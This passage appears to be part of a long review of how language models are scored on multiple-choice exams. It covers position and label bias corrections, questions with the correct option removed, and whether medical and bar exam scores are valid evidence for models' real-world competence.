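### Removing the correct answer from medical questions

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the same method to MedQA. They sampled 100 questions and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked whether this was the right answer, which left 68 questions. Six models answered the original and altered versions of these, reasoning step by step.

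| Model | Correct on original | Correct on altered | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 (92.6%) | 57 (83.8%) | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 (95.6%) | 54 (79.4%) | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 (88.2%) | 42 (61.8%) | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 (92.6%) | 40 (58.8%) | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58 (85.3%) | 33 (48.5%) | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 (80.9%) | 29 (42.6%) | 38.2 |

These figures come from the article's table. Its text instead gives drops of 23 questions for Claude, 25 for Gemini and 18 for GPT-4o, so it isn't clear which of those three models' scores fell the most. The scores of the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, clearly fell the least.

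Bedi and colleagues argue that the clinical reasoning is the same in both versions, so a model that reasons should do equally well on both. They take the drop as a sign of pattern matching, where the models choose answers through familiar associations rather than by working through the case.

The clinician's check also raises a problem for the larger MMLU experiment. About a third of the sampled MedQA questions didn't make the final set. Sánchez Salido and colleagues used a program to screen out questions whose options already included phrases such as "none of the above", but no expert checked whether the new answer was correct. Some of the errors they counted may therefore be reasonable answers to flawed questions.

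### Seven versions of each medical question

Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, tested whether answers survive a wider range of changes. They took 1,259 questions from MedQA, 1,000 from MedMCQA (a collection from Indian medical entrance exams) and 895 from the medical parts of MMLU. Each question has seven versions:

- the standard list
- the correct option always at D
- no labels
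- Roman numerals as labels
- an instruction to pick the three wrong options
- "None of the provided options" in place of the correct answer
- no options, with the model writing its own answer

The paper reports average accuracy, the number of questions a model got right in all seven versions, and the number on which its choice stayed the same in all seven, whether right or wrong.

| Model | Average accuracy | Right in all seven | Same choice in all seven | Accuracy with "None of the provided options" |
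|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 84.4% | 58.0% | 62.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7% | 54.1% | 61.2% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 45.6% | 50.7% | 55.2% |
| MedGemma 4B | 52.1% | 3.3% | 6.2% | 5.9% |

The scores in the last column account for much of the gap between the first two. To be right in all seven versions, a model must be right in the "None of the provided options" version, so GPT-5 mini could not have scored above 64.1% on the stricter measure. It scored between 81% and 91% on each of the other six versions, and requiring those to be right too lowered its score by only six more points.

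Extra medical training didn't consistently help. MedGemma got all seven versions right less often than the general model it came from (3.3% against 6.3%), but Llama 3 8B did better with medical training than without it (12.9% against 8.9%).

The researchers also hid the questions from the three strongest models. The models still typically scored 40% to 50% on medical questions from the options alone, even though MedQA questions average 118 words. They got every version right for fewer than 10% of the questions. Cocchieri and colleagues conclude that the models were using fragile shortcuts. But that last figure was almost bound to be low, because one version both hides the question and removes the correct answer.

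### Is "none of the others" simply a harder question?

The main objection to these experiments is that people also find such questions harder. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42% when "none of the above" was the correct answer. That drop doesn't by itself show that the students had been matching patterns, and a similar drop in a model's score doesn't show it either.

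The anaphylaxis question shows why the altered version is harder. With adrenaline removed, the options are an antihistamine, oxygen, a corticosteroid and "none of the other answers". Patients with anaphylaxis often receive oxygen, but in the original question a candidate only has to see that adrenaline is a better first treatment. The altered version requires the candidate to think of adrenaline unprompted and be sure enough of it to reject oxygen.

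Tam and colleagues replaced the correct option with "None of the above" in MMLU questions they judged suitable for the change, then tested 28 models. DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 90.8% to 65.7%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 90.1% to 60.3%. Scores stayed close to normal when the phrase replaced a wrong option, so the phrase alone didn't cause the drops.

The drop also varied by subject, averaging 18% in college mathematics and 66% in business ethics. A model can calculate the answer to a mathematics question and detect that it is missing from the options, but it is more likely to answer an ethics question by comparing the options, one of which will always look best.

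Unfamiliarity with the format also seems to matter. When the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on questions containing the phrase, its score on questions where the phrase was correct rose from 28.5% to 57.7%. Its score on ordinary questions barely changed, which suggests that it had learned little about the subjects. But its score on questions where the phrase was wrong fell from 64.1% to 54.7%, so part of the gain came from choosing the phrase more readily.

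To find out whether the drop is specific to models, researchers would need to give the same questions to people. They could test doctors or medical students on the 68 questions from Bedi and colleagues, showing half of the participants the original version of each question and the other half the altered version. The participants' scores on the originals should be similar to the models'. If the participants' scores fell just as far on the altered questions, the drop would not be evidence of a failing specific to models. Neither Bedi and colleagues nor Sánchez Salido and colleagues made this comparison, although the latter call for one.

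Even if models' scores fell further than people's when the right option was removed, that wouldn't prove the models rely on pattern matching. They might be able to produce the answer but still tend to pick one of the listed options. A tester can check this by first asking the question with no options. If a model answers "adrenaline" unaided but picks oxygen when adrenaline is missing from the list, it can produce the right answer but fails to use it to rule out the wrong ones.

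*ReMedQA* provides some evidence that this happens. Of all the multiple-choice versions, models' answers to the one with "None of the provided options" agreed least with the answers they wrote without options. Failing to notice that the right option is missing would matter in practice even if pattern matching isn't the cause, because a doctor who asks a model to choose between several treatments may have left out the right one.

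## Which corrections for label and order effects work?

A tester can cancel a model's preference for a letter or position by repeating the question so that each option appears once in every position. If the model favors A, the correct answer and each wrong answer then benefit from that preference once.

### Asking in every rotation

In the method Zheng and colleagues called cyclic permutation, the tester asks a four-option question four times, rotating the options so that each appears once beside every label, and then averages each option's probabilities. If adrenaline gets 0.70 beside A, 0.42 beside B, 0.58 beside C and 0.50 beside D, its average is 0.55. Using all 24 possible orders would take six times as many requests.

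On ARC-Challenge, averaging over the rotations lowered RStd by 8.6 points and raised accuracy by 5.7 points across twenty models from 2023. Weak models gained the most. Llama 2 7B rose from 36.0% to 55.8%, while GPT-3.5 rose only from 84.3% to 85.0%.

When a service returns only text, the tester can count votes instead of averaging probabilities, but votes carry less information. A model that answers A in every rotation gives each option one vote, so all four tie. When Hanna and Feng used voting on MMLU, accuracy rose by 0.3 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 2.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Voting combined with written reasoning gave the highest accuracy of any strategy they tried in seven of eight combinations of model and test.

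A voted score comes from asking the model each question four times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 90.3% on MMLU with reasoning and voting but 86.8% with reasoning alone, so someone who asks each question once should expect the lower score.

### Dividing out the preference for a letter

Zheng and colleagues also proposed a cheaper method, PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation". It treats the probability of a letter as the product of two things: the model's general preference for that letter, called the prior, and its belief in the option beside it. Dividing by the prior should leave the belief:

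corrected probability = (observed probability ÷ prior) ÷ sum of these ratios over all the options

To estimate the prior, the tester asks a small sample of the questions, such as 5%, in every rotation of their options. For each question, the tester averages the logarithm of each letter's probability across the rotations. Every option appears beside every letter once, so the content adds the same amount to all four averages, and any difference between them comes from the letters. The tester then converts the averages back into probabilities and averages those over the sampled questions, without needing an answer key.

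Suppose a model has a prior of 0.40 for A and 0.20 for each of the other letters.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed probability | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Prior | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Observed ÷ prior | 1.00 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Corrected probability | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

Dividing each ratio by their sum, 4, gives the last row. The answer changes from A to B. A was ahead only because the model favours the label A on every question.

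With a 5% sample, PriDe needs about 1.15 requests per four-option question instead of four. On ARC-Challenge, it lowered RStd by 5.6 points on average and raised accuracy by 1.3. This was about two thirds of the reduction in bias achieved with four requests, but much less of the gain in accuracy. A prior estimated in one subject area also worked reasonably well in others.

PriDe assumes that a model has the same preference on every question, and it can make a small preference worse. Llama 2 70B had an RStd of only 2.3 on ARC-Challenge, and PriDe raised it to 5.2. The method also needs answer probabilities. For GPT-3.5, Zheng and colleagues had to estimate them by sampling 100 answers to each prompt.

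### Removing a lean without stabilising the answers

In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) compared prior correction with a form of averaging on 41 open models and 12 tests. For the averaging, they asked each question with its options in one order and in reverse, multiplied the two probabilities of each option, and chose the option with the largest product.

Both methods roughly halved how much accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer. Averaging also removed about a third of the flips, while prior correction removed almost none.

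The reason lies in how a lean towards some letters arises. If a model chooses the same content in all four rotations, its four answers fall once on each letter. Only questions with changing answers can make the totals uneven, which leads to an exact formula:

unevenness of all answers = flip rate × unevenness of the answers to questions that flip

Here unevenness is the standard deviation of the letters' shares. A model that flips on 40% of questions with a mild unevenness of 0.05 gets 0.02, the same as a model that flips on 10% with a strong unevenness of 0.20. Prior correction mainly reduces unevenness, so it would probably do little for a model like Claude Haiku 4.5, whose MMLU answers often changed but hardly favoured any position.

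Asking in only two orders leaves some of the lean. An option that comes first in one order comes last in the other, so it gets the preference for both A and D, while the middle options get those for B and C. With the prior in the table, the outer options would get a factor of 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08 and the middle ones 0.04. Ok and colleagues reduced both the lean and the flips by applying prior correction before multiplying.

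Averaging sometimes produced the same wrong answer in every order. A lower flip rate therefore doesn't prove that a test is better unless accuracy doesn't fall.

### Identical labels and whole answers

Nowak and colleagues put the same dash before every option and told the model to repeat its chosen option word for word. A small program then compared the reply with each option using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and picked the closest. This method takes one request per question, and it added about 3% to the running time for Gemma 3 12B on CommonsenseQA.

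Researchers moved the correct answer to each position in turn and measured how much accuracy varied. Across thirteen models and five tests, the variance was about a third of what it was with letter labels. Variance is a squared measure, so the typical spread in percentage points fell by about 40%.

This figure partly reflects an unusual set-up. On four of the tests, the researchers also moved the correct answers in the worked examples, which gave the models a pattern to copy. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, they left the examples unchanged, and the variance still fell by half.

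The method did not help on the longer lists of MMLU-Pro. The variance was the same on average as with letters, and some models lost a lot of accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B's average over all orders fell from 54.8% to 42.8%, although Gemma 3 12B's rose from 49.2% to 55.6%. Dashes remove the letters but do not change the order of the options, and Nowak and colleagues did not try to correct for position. With dashes, Phi-4 scored 52.8% in the original order of MMLU-Pro but averaged 39.6% over all orders.

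### Free answers matched to the key

If the model never sees the options, neither their letters nor their order can affect its answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave models only the question and let them answer in their own words. A second model, the matcher, then received the question, the reply and the correct answer, and judged whether the reply meant the same as the correct answer. A good matcher would accept "epinephrine" when the correct answer is "adrenaline".

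They first tested this on hard mathematics problems, where a program can check free answers reliably. They measured agreement with that program on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Method | Agreement with the program |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judging replies without the correct answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B matching replies to the correct answer | 0.97 |
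| DeepSeek-V3 matching replies to the correct answer | 0.98 |

Qwen3 1.7B is hundreds of times smaller than DeepSeek-V3, but as a matcher it only has to compare two answers, which is much easier than solving the problem. When people graded free answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA questions by hand, recent matchers agreed with them about as well as the graders agreed with one another. Multiple choice agreed much less, and older matchers would have done worse than recent ones. Some models ranked differently under matching than under multiple choice. In the study, matching cost no more in practice than multiple choice.

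In 85% of the disagreements, the model chose the correct option but could not produce the answer unaided. This can happen without any preference for a letter, so the low agreement for multiple choice doesn't measure label or order effects.

Answer matching also works only for questions that have one clear answer without the options. It can be used for "Which treatment should a patient with anaphylaxis receive first?" but not for "Which of these statements is true?" Chandak and colleagues filtered out unsuitable questions before the human grading, so an answer-matching score may cover a different set of questions from the original test.

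### Scoring each option alone

Another way to remove order effects is to show the model the question with one option at a time. Hanna and Feng asked the model to score each option from 0 to 100 and took the option with the highest score. This needs four requests for a four-option question.

Isolated scoring fails on options such as "all of the above". Suppose a question asks for a sign of anaphylaxis and the options are hives, wheezing, low blood pressure and "all of the above". The first three are all true, so each deserves a high score on its own. The fourth is the correct answer, but it refers to a list that isn't in the prompt. On the 78 MMLU questions with options of this kind, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy was 53.8% with isolated scoring and 75.6% with the ordinary list. Claude's was 60.3% and 83.3%.

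On the other 1,062 questions, GPT-4.1 mini scored slightly higher with isolated scoring (84.7%) than without it (82.3%). Qwen2.5-7B scored about six points lower with isolated scoring, so these options were not the only reason the method lowered its score.

GPT, Qwen and Llama nearly always gave scores in multiples of five, so two options often tied for the top score. For both Qwen and Llama, whether the answer was correct depended on how the tester broke the tie in about a fifth of MMLU questions, so Llama's accuracy could have been anywhere from 47% to 68%.

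### Making the model blind to order

A tester with access to a model's internal workings can have it process all the options without their order. Normally, a model numbers the tokens in a prompt and lets each token draw only on earlier ones, so the last option can draw on the first but not the reverse.

In *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, McIlroy-Young, Brown and colleagues (2024) gave every option the same starting position number and made the model process each option without access to the others. The model can still use all the options when it processes the text after the list. Reordering the options then can't change the output, provided that they have no numbers or letters, which would reintroduce information about their order.

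For Llama 2 models on MMLU, accuracy with this method was within or above the middle half of the scores from 24 ordinary orderings. The method makes the answers stable without making the model much better or worse. *Order Independence With Finetuning* (Brown and McIlroy-Young, 2025), a follow-up, trained models on prompts in the new format, which raised accuracy where the method had lowered it.

Cheng and colleagues adapted the idea to three small models that read images as well as text. Accuracy fell on average, because the models had learned to read their input in order. They recovered accuracy by training each altered model to match the original's option probabilities. The altered Qwen and InternVL models then beat majority voting in both average accuracy and the share of questions they got right in every order, and they needed only one request per question. Outside testers can't use this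 method on commercial models whose weights are secret.

### Estimating position preference from the answers

Statistical models try to separate ability from position preference after the test, without any extra requests. Luo and colleagues' adjustment, which changed rankings without bringing them closer to those from text scoring, is one example. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, built a more detailed one from 189 language models' answers to 31,554 questions. It uses the probability of every option rather than just whether the answer was correct. At its centre is a formula for how strongly an option attracts a language model:

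attraction = sharpness × (slope × ability + baseline appeal + position preference)

Each option has its own slope and baseline appeal. On the anaphylaxis question, adrenaline would have a positive slope, because more capable models choose it more often. Each language model has its own ability, position preference and sharpness, which reflects how confident its answers are. Another part accounts for a model falling back on a fixed pattern of letters when a question is too hard for it.

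For 48 of the models, Fei and colleagues compared the estimated abilities with scores from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two replies. The rank correlation with Arena scores was 0.920 for the estimated abilities and 0.866 for plain accuracy. The correction for position may have contributed little to this improvement, because the formula predicted the top choice in unseen answers 70.7% of the time with the correction and 70.6% without it.

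The method also can't detect a preference that all the models share. If every model favoured C equally, the formula could treat this bias as the appeal of the third option in each question. Only reordering the options would reveal it. Like PriDe, the method needs option probabilities, which many services don't provide.

### A direct comparison

Hanna and Feng compared several strategies on the same questions. In some, the model first answered in words, with the options either visible or hidden. Then either the same model or a program matched the answer to an option. The program looked for the same words first, then for similar embeddings. The table shows their MMLU results for two of the four models.

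| Strategy | Requests | GPT-4.1 mini accuracy | GPT-4.1 mini flip rate | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter only | 1 | 81.8% | 20.3% | 74.3% | 31.2% |
| Reasoning, then letter | 1 | 89.1% | 13.1% | 75.3% | 33.8% |
| Options visible, matched by model | 2 | 84.2% | 16.8% | 73.3% | 31.8% |
| Options hidden, matched by model | 2 | 81.6% | 12.6% | 68.5% | 31.8% |
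| Options visible, matched by similarity | 1 | 83.4% | 16.9% | 59.2% | 29.4% |
| Options hidden, matched by similarity | 1 | 46.7% | 0% | 40.7% | 0% |

Accuracy and stability often did not change together. Hiding the options and using a model to match the answer to one of them cut GPT's flip rate by more than a third but left its accuracy unchanged. The method in the last row is perfectly stable but has by far the lowest accuracy. For Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning lowered RStd from 5.6 to 0.8 but left the flip rate above 50%.

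Hiding the options lowered scores most when the matcher relied on similarity. GPT lost 37 points with similarity matching but fewer than 3 when a model did the matching. A model that can't see the options words its answer in its own way, and similarity is a poor guide to whether two different phrases mean the same thing. Nowak and colleagues' models see the options and copy one, which helps explain why their method works better.

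The order of the options had an effect even when they were hidden at first. The first answer stayed fixed, but the matcher had to choose from a list, and reordering that list changed its choice on 12.6% of questions for GPT and 49.4% for Llama. Chandak and colleagues avoid this because their matcher compares the reply only with the correct answer.

All four models are small, and each strategy used only one set of prompts, so different wording could change which strategy does best. The large differences caused by similarity matching are less likely to disappear.

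### Has the correction removed a bias or changed the task?

With rotation and PriDe, the model still chooses from a list. When the options are hidden, it has to produce an answer, and when each option is scored alone, it has to judge a statement without seeing the alternatives. These tasks require different skills, so a change in score between them can't show how much of the original score came from letters or order. GPT-4.1 mini scores 84.2% with the options visible and 81.6% with them hidden, but the difference may just be the help it gets from seeing the possible answers.

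The skill to test depends on how the model will be used. A doctor choosing between four named treatments needs a model that compares them well in any order. Rotating the answer options can test this. A parent describing a child's symptoms supplies no options, so a test with free answers is closer to that situation.

Rotation is the safest choice for most multiple-choice tests. It keeps the task the same, works with any model that returns text, and shows which answers change when the options move, as well as correcting for those changes. PriDe is a reasonable substitute when requests are expensive, probabilities are available, and the model clearly favors certain labels. The strongest reasoning models hardly changed their answers in Satla and Nagaraj's tests, so testers may only need to check that these models need no correction.

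### What a score report should contain

Testers should report the average accuracy over several orderings of the options, preferably all the rotations, and the accuracy for each position of the correct answer. They should keep options such as "all of the above" last or report those questions separately. If they use a correction, they should publish the uncorrected score beside the corrected one.

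The report should also give the share of questions on which the chosen content changed, and how many of those changes went from right to wrong, from wrong to right, or from one wrong answer to another. It should separately count replies that the marking program could not read. Similarity matching failed to place 219 of Qwen's 1,140 answers even with the options visible, and these failures account for most of its 15-point loss.

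Finally, the tester should resend some questions unchanged to measure how often answers vary by chance. The number of identical requests should equal the number of orderings so that the two counts can be compared. Hanna and Feng repeated 100 questions from each test for four of their strategies but did not repeat the cyclic permutation runs. They note that chance may therefore explain some of the flips they counted.

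## What does passing a professional exam show about a person, and about a model?

Averaging over every ordering of the options gives a fairer multiple-choice score, but it still measures performance on exam questions. People who announce that a model has passed a medical licensing exam usually want to suggest more, because a person who passes may go on to treat patients. Whether the score supports that larger claim is a question of validity rather than consistency.

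### Validity as an argument

The theory of validity comes from psychologists who wanted to measure qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence and depression. They call such a quality a construct. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that a test of a construct needs support from a network of predictions. Scores should rise and fall with the things that theory connects to the construct, and not with unrelated ones.

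They distinguished this from two simpler kinds of evidence, criterion validity (whether scores predict some outcome outside the test) and content validity (whether the questions cover the subject). *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a content validity check on a standard depression questionnaire. The questionnaire covered six of the nine official criteria for depression well and two partly, and left out agitation.

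Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that all evidence of validity is about how people interpret and use a score. On this view, an exam isn't valid or invalid in itself. The same result can be good evidence that a student has learned the course but poor evidence that she can run a hospital ward at night.

Michael Kane turned this into a method. Anyone who wants to use a score sets out the steps from the candidate's answers to the final decision, then looks for evidence on each one. A licensing exam has four steps (scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision), and if one fails, the others can't make up for it.

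### One question through Kane's chain

Suppose a candidate for a medical licence answers the anaphylaxis question with C, intramuscular adrenaline.

The scoring step turns her performance into a score. She gets a mark because C matches the answer key. The mark reflects knowledge only if the key is right and she chose C for its content, rather than guessing with a one in four chance of being right. When a model takes the exam, the label and order effects are faults in this step.

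Generalisation is the inference from a candidate's score to how she would do on all the questions the exam could have included. One question on anaphylaxis covers very little of medicine, so the exam includes hundreds. If those questions are a fair sample, she would have scored about the same on a different set.

Extrapolation is the step from the domain of exam questions to practice. When a parent carries in a child with swollen lips, the doctor has to notice the child's breathing, ask what he ate, think of anaphylaxis, choose a treatment without a list of four options, work out the dose for his weight, inject it and watch for a second reaction. The exam question tested one part of this. Extrapolation assumes that candidates who know more of the domain also tend to do the rest better.

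The last step is deciding whether to license someone based on how they are expected to practise. Even if high scorers treat patients better, the licensing board still has to justify its pass mark, because setting it too low would let in unsafe doctors and setting it too high would turn away good ones.

### Doctors' scores and their patients' outcomes

Researchers have tested the extrapolation step for doctors by linking exam scores to hospital records. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025, *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*) used records of patients admitted to Pennsylvania hospitals with heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia, stroke or chronic lung disease. They adjusted for the patient's age and other illnesses, and for characteristics of the doctor and the hospital. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024, *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone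 Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*) compared newly trained hospital doctors who worked in the same hospital. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM, 2025) reported a similar study of an open-book assessment that doctors take in quarterly instalments.

| Study | Doctors | Comparison | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abulela and colleagues | 1,744 | Licensing score one standard deviation higher | Odds of dying in hospital 6% lower (95% interval 1% to 11%) |
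| Gray and colleagues | 6,898 | Top quarter against bottom quarter on the certification exam | 8.0% fewer within seven days (3.1% to 13.0%) |
| ABIM | More than 4,000 | Top quarter against bottom quarter on the open-book assessment | 8% fewer within seven days |

These effects are small for any one patient, but they add up over a doctor's career or across a country's hospitals. In Pennsylvania, 2.7% of the patients died, so odds 6% lower would mean between one and two fewer deaths per thousand patients.

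The studies are observational, and doctors with high scores may differ in other ways. That matters less than usual, because a licensing board needs the score to predict good care, whether or not the knowledge causes it. Researchers at organisations that run the exams took part in all three studies. ABIM compared doctors' scores with the deaths of patients they had treated in the two years before the assessment, so its result shows an association but doesn't test whether scores predict later deaths.

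Supervisors' ratings predicted patient outcomes less well than exams did. Gray and colleagues found no significant difference in deaths or readmissions between patients of doctors whose supervisors had rated them high at the end of training and patients of those rated low. *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance*, a review, reports that in family medicine, licensing scores predicted later exam scores but not supervisors' ratings. If the ratings are a poor guide to how patients fare, the licensing exam's failure to predict them is only weak evidence against it.

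All of this evidence comes from people who passed. Candidates who never get a licence have no patients, so nobody can see how they would have done. Abulela and colleagues argue that their result probably understates the true association because the weakest candidates are missing. The studies also compare only licensed doctors with each other, so they don't test whether the pass mark is in the right place.

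### Lawyers' scores and their work

The bar exam, which American states use to license lawyers, has weaker support. *Putting the bar to the test* compared the exam results of recently licensed Nevada lawyers with ratings of their work. The researchers invited 1,414 lawyers, and 524 took part. Supervisors, colleagues and judges rated them on 26 skills, using a five-point scale that described behaviour at each level. Most of the lawyers also rated themselves on five skills.

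Lawyers who scored one standard deviation higher got ratings about 4% higher from judges and 2% higher from supervisors, and rated themselves 1% higher. These are percentages of the top rating, so 4% is 0.2 points. Colleagues' ratings didn't change with the score. The multiple-choice part of the exam explained no more than 10% of the variation in any group's ratings.

Nevada Lawyer (2023), the state bar's magazine, called the relationship with multiple-choice scores "negligible, although positive", which is a little harsh. Explaining 10% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3, which is weak but not negligible, and ratings by busy colleagues are noisy, which would hide part of any real link. The lawyers were also volunteers who chose their own raters. Because the study used first-attempt scores, it includes some people who failed at first, but only those who later passed.

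Another approach is to compare exam results with later misconduct. *Putting the bar to the test* cites a study of 7,256 Tennessee lawyers in which those who passed the bar exam on the second attempt were twice as likely to be disciplined as those who passed on the first. But discipline is rare (about one American lawyer in 400 was disciplined in 2019), and many of the reasons for it, such as not returning clients' calls, have little to do with legal knowledge.

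Rozema (2021), in *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?*, avoided the problem of observing only those who passed. Some states used to let graduates of certain law schools practise without taking the exam, and four of them ended this in the 1980s. Rozema compared lawyers from before and after the change. The two groups received public sanctions at similar rates for the first ten years of their careers. Small differences appeared after that, and larger but still modest ones after twenty years. If the exam requirement protects clients from misconduct, the effect is modest and takes at least ten years to appear.

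Some bar officials claim less for the exam than the public does. A slide deck from AccessLex (2024), a legal education organisation, quotes California's head of admissions, who described the exam as confirmation that graduates had learned what law school taught them and said it was "not designed to predict success as a lawyer". In Kane's terms, she was defending the first two steps and leaving the third to other means. For doctors, years of supervised hospital work serve that purpose. Most American lawyers don't need a period of supervised work, and a Nevada commission has recommended adding one.

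### What an exam leaves to other evidence

For the strongest models, the first two steps now look fairly sound. Relabelling and reordering the answer options barely changed their answers, and high scores have carried over to a new medical exam. But scores fall when testers remove the correct option, so this conclusion applies only to ordinary exam questions.

Extrapolating from exam scores to performance at work is less reliable for models than for people. An exam for people can leave out abilities that nearly every adult has or that training will supply. A medical graduate can see that a child is struggling to breathe, remember what the parent said a minute ago, and tell a senior colleague that she is stuck. She might lack medical knowledge, so the exam tests that. The evidence linking doctors' scores to patients' deaths comes entirely from people who also had the other abilities, and a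 model may have the knowledge without them.

A person's exam score may also predict good care for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Someone who studies hard for an exam may also check a drug chart twice, but a model's score is not evidence of that habit.

Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, make this argument about the bar exam, which OpenAI had said GPT-4 could pass. Critics have long complained that the exam gives too much weight to knowledge of legal subjects and too little to practical skills, which are harder to test on paper. Kapoor and colleagues point out that this problem is worse for models than for people, because models are best at recalling subject matter. Textbooks and court cases contain thousands of situations close to those in the questions, so a model may be able to answer them with shallower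 reasoning than a new case would require. They conclude that human exams lack construct validity for models. They give good reasons to doubt the extrapolation from exam scores to legal work, but they did not measure how far it fails.

The decision that follows a passing score also differs for a model. A doctor's licence is one safeguard among several, and a board can revoke it if she turns out to be dangerous. A gap in her knowledge also affects only her own patients, while a model with the same gap has it in every conversation.

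### Exam questions matched to patient records

Alaa and colleagues tried to measure how well models' results on exam questions carry over to real cases. They took MedQA questions whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis, and matched each to ten of a large hospital's notes in which the doctor's plan included that drug or diagnosis. If MedQA measures usable medical knowledge, a model that gets the question right should usually get the matching cases right.

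Answering the exam question correctly helped the models only a little on the hospital cases. Llama 3 was right on 48% of all the hospital cases and 56% of those whose exam question it had answered correctly. For GPT-4, the figures were 28% and 29%. GPT-4 beat Llama 3 on MedQA, 71% to 54%, but did worse on the hospital cases. Across the seven models in the paper's table, the correlation between MedQA and hospital-case scores is about zero.

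Several things besides a lack of usable knowledge could explain this. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the hospital notes, which lowered its score. Unlike MedQA, the hospital cases didn't list answer options. The notes also contained far more medical detail than the exam questions, much of it irrelevant. Alaa and colleagues accept that the matching may be poor, because two patients who need the same drug may otherwise have little in common. They didn't report results for doctors on the same cases, so we can't tell whether exam success would have predicted performance much better for people. The models are now old, so the experiment is most useful as a design that hospitals could repeat with current ones, without sharing their records.

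### Do the questions measure the same thing in models and people?

Before psychologists carry a test from one group of people to another, they check for measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, argue that anyone who gives a human test to a model should do the same. For an exam, the condition is that for every question and every level of ability:

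P(correct | ability, model) = P(correct | ability, person)

A person and a model with the same ability should be equally likely to answer a given question correctly. Suppose a graduate and a model both score 80% in pharmacology. The graduate misses questions about obscure drug interactions, while the model gets those right but miscalculates doses for children. Their totals are equal but reflect different abilities, and the model's errors may be more dangerous.

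The clearest failures so far come from personality questionnaires, which include reversed statements as a check. A person who agrees with "I am talkative" should disagree with "I am quiet". The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that models often agree with both. Sühr and colleagues point out that the two answers then cancel out, leaving a total near the middle of the scale, close to the human average. A researcher who looked only at totals would conclude that the model had an ordinary human personality.

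Evidence on exams is less direct. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews attempts to try out new questions on models instead of school pupils. Strong models outscored at least 95% of pupils on American national tests of reading and mathematics. When researchers told OpenAI's o1 to answer as various kinds of pupil, it still got 99.0% right. Models that rarely make mistakes can't reproduce pupils' mistakes. But this failure may be only because the tests were too easy for the models, so it doesn't show that the questions measure something different in them.

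Some uses of exam scores also don't require invariance. A tester needs it to apply evidence about people to models, for example to argue that a model scoring in the top quarter will save lives because doctors in the top quarter do. The tester could instead collect new evidence on whether exam scores predict good conduct among models. If they did, the scores would be useful even if they measured something quite different in people.

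### The case for exam scores

The simplest defence of exams is that knowledge is necessary, though not sufficient. A model that doesn't know to give adrenaline first can't be trusted with a child in anaphylaxis. On this view, an exam is a way to reject models that score low before testing the rest further.

This is mostly right, but a low score can come from the format, as when a small model knows an answer but can't match it to a letter. Professionals can also look things up. In *Putting the bar to the test*, 16 practising lawyers, all with an award for excellence, took a mock version of the multiple-choice bar exam, and none of them would have passed. The sample was small and the lawyers had no reason to try hard, but the result suggests that good lawyers don't remember everything on the exam. A model with access to reliable sources might not need to either.

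A bolder defence is that models with higher exam scores also tend to be better at other things. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gave 1,100 medical exam questions to 71 models and compared the resulting ranking with rankings from other tests. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 when they disagree on every pair. The last column converts tau into the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, ignoring ties.

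| Other test | Models in both | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public votes on medical replies | 36 | 0.57 | 78% |
| Experts' votes on medical replies | 21 | 0.44 | 72% |
| Safety of replies, judged by a language model | 14 | 0.51 | 75% |
| Open-ended medical questions | 12 | 0.46 | 73% |
| Summaries of clinical notes | 14 | −0.30 | 35% |

Of two models, the one with the higher exam score usually also did better on the safety test, which supports using exams to compare models. The negative figure for summaries could be due to chance, since there were only 14 models, but there is no sign that exam scores help predict that skill.

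The table can't show that any model is safe, because even the top-ranked model can give dangerous advice. It is also less useful for choosing between two leading models. The 71 models ranged from 3 billion to over 400 billion parameters, and a very large model unsurprisingly beats a very small one at nearly everything. Among models that all score about 95%, exam scores may not help much in judging which is safer.

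### Separating medical ability from size

If large models do better on every test, any two tests will correlate, whether or not they measure related abilities. Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose that across many models an exam has a correlation of 0.70 with safe advice, and that both have a correlation of 0.80 with model size. The correlation that remains among models of the same size is:

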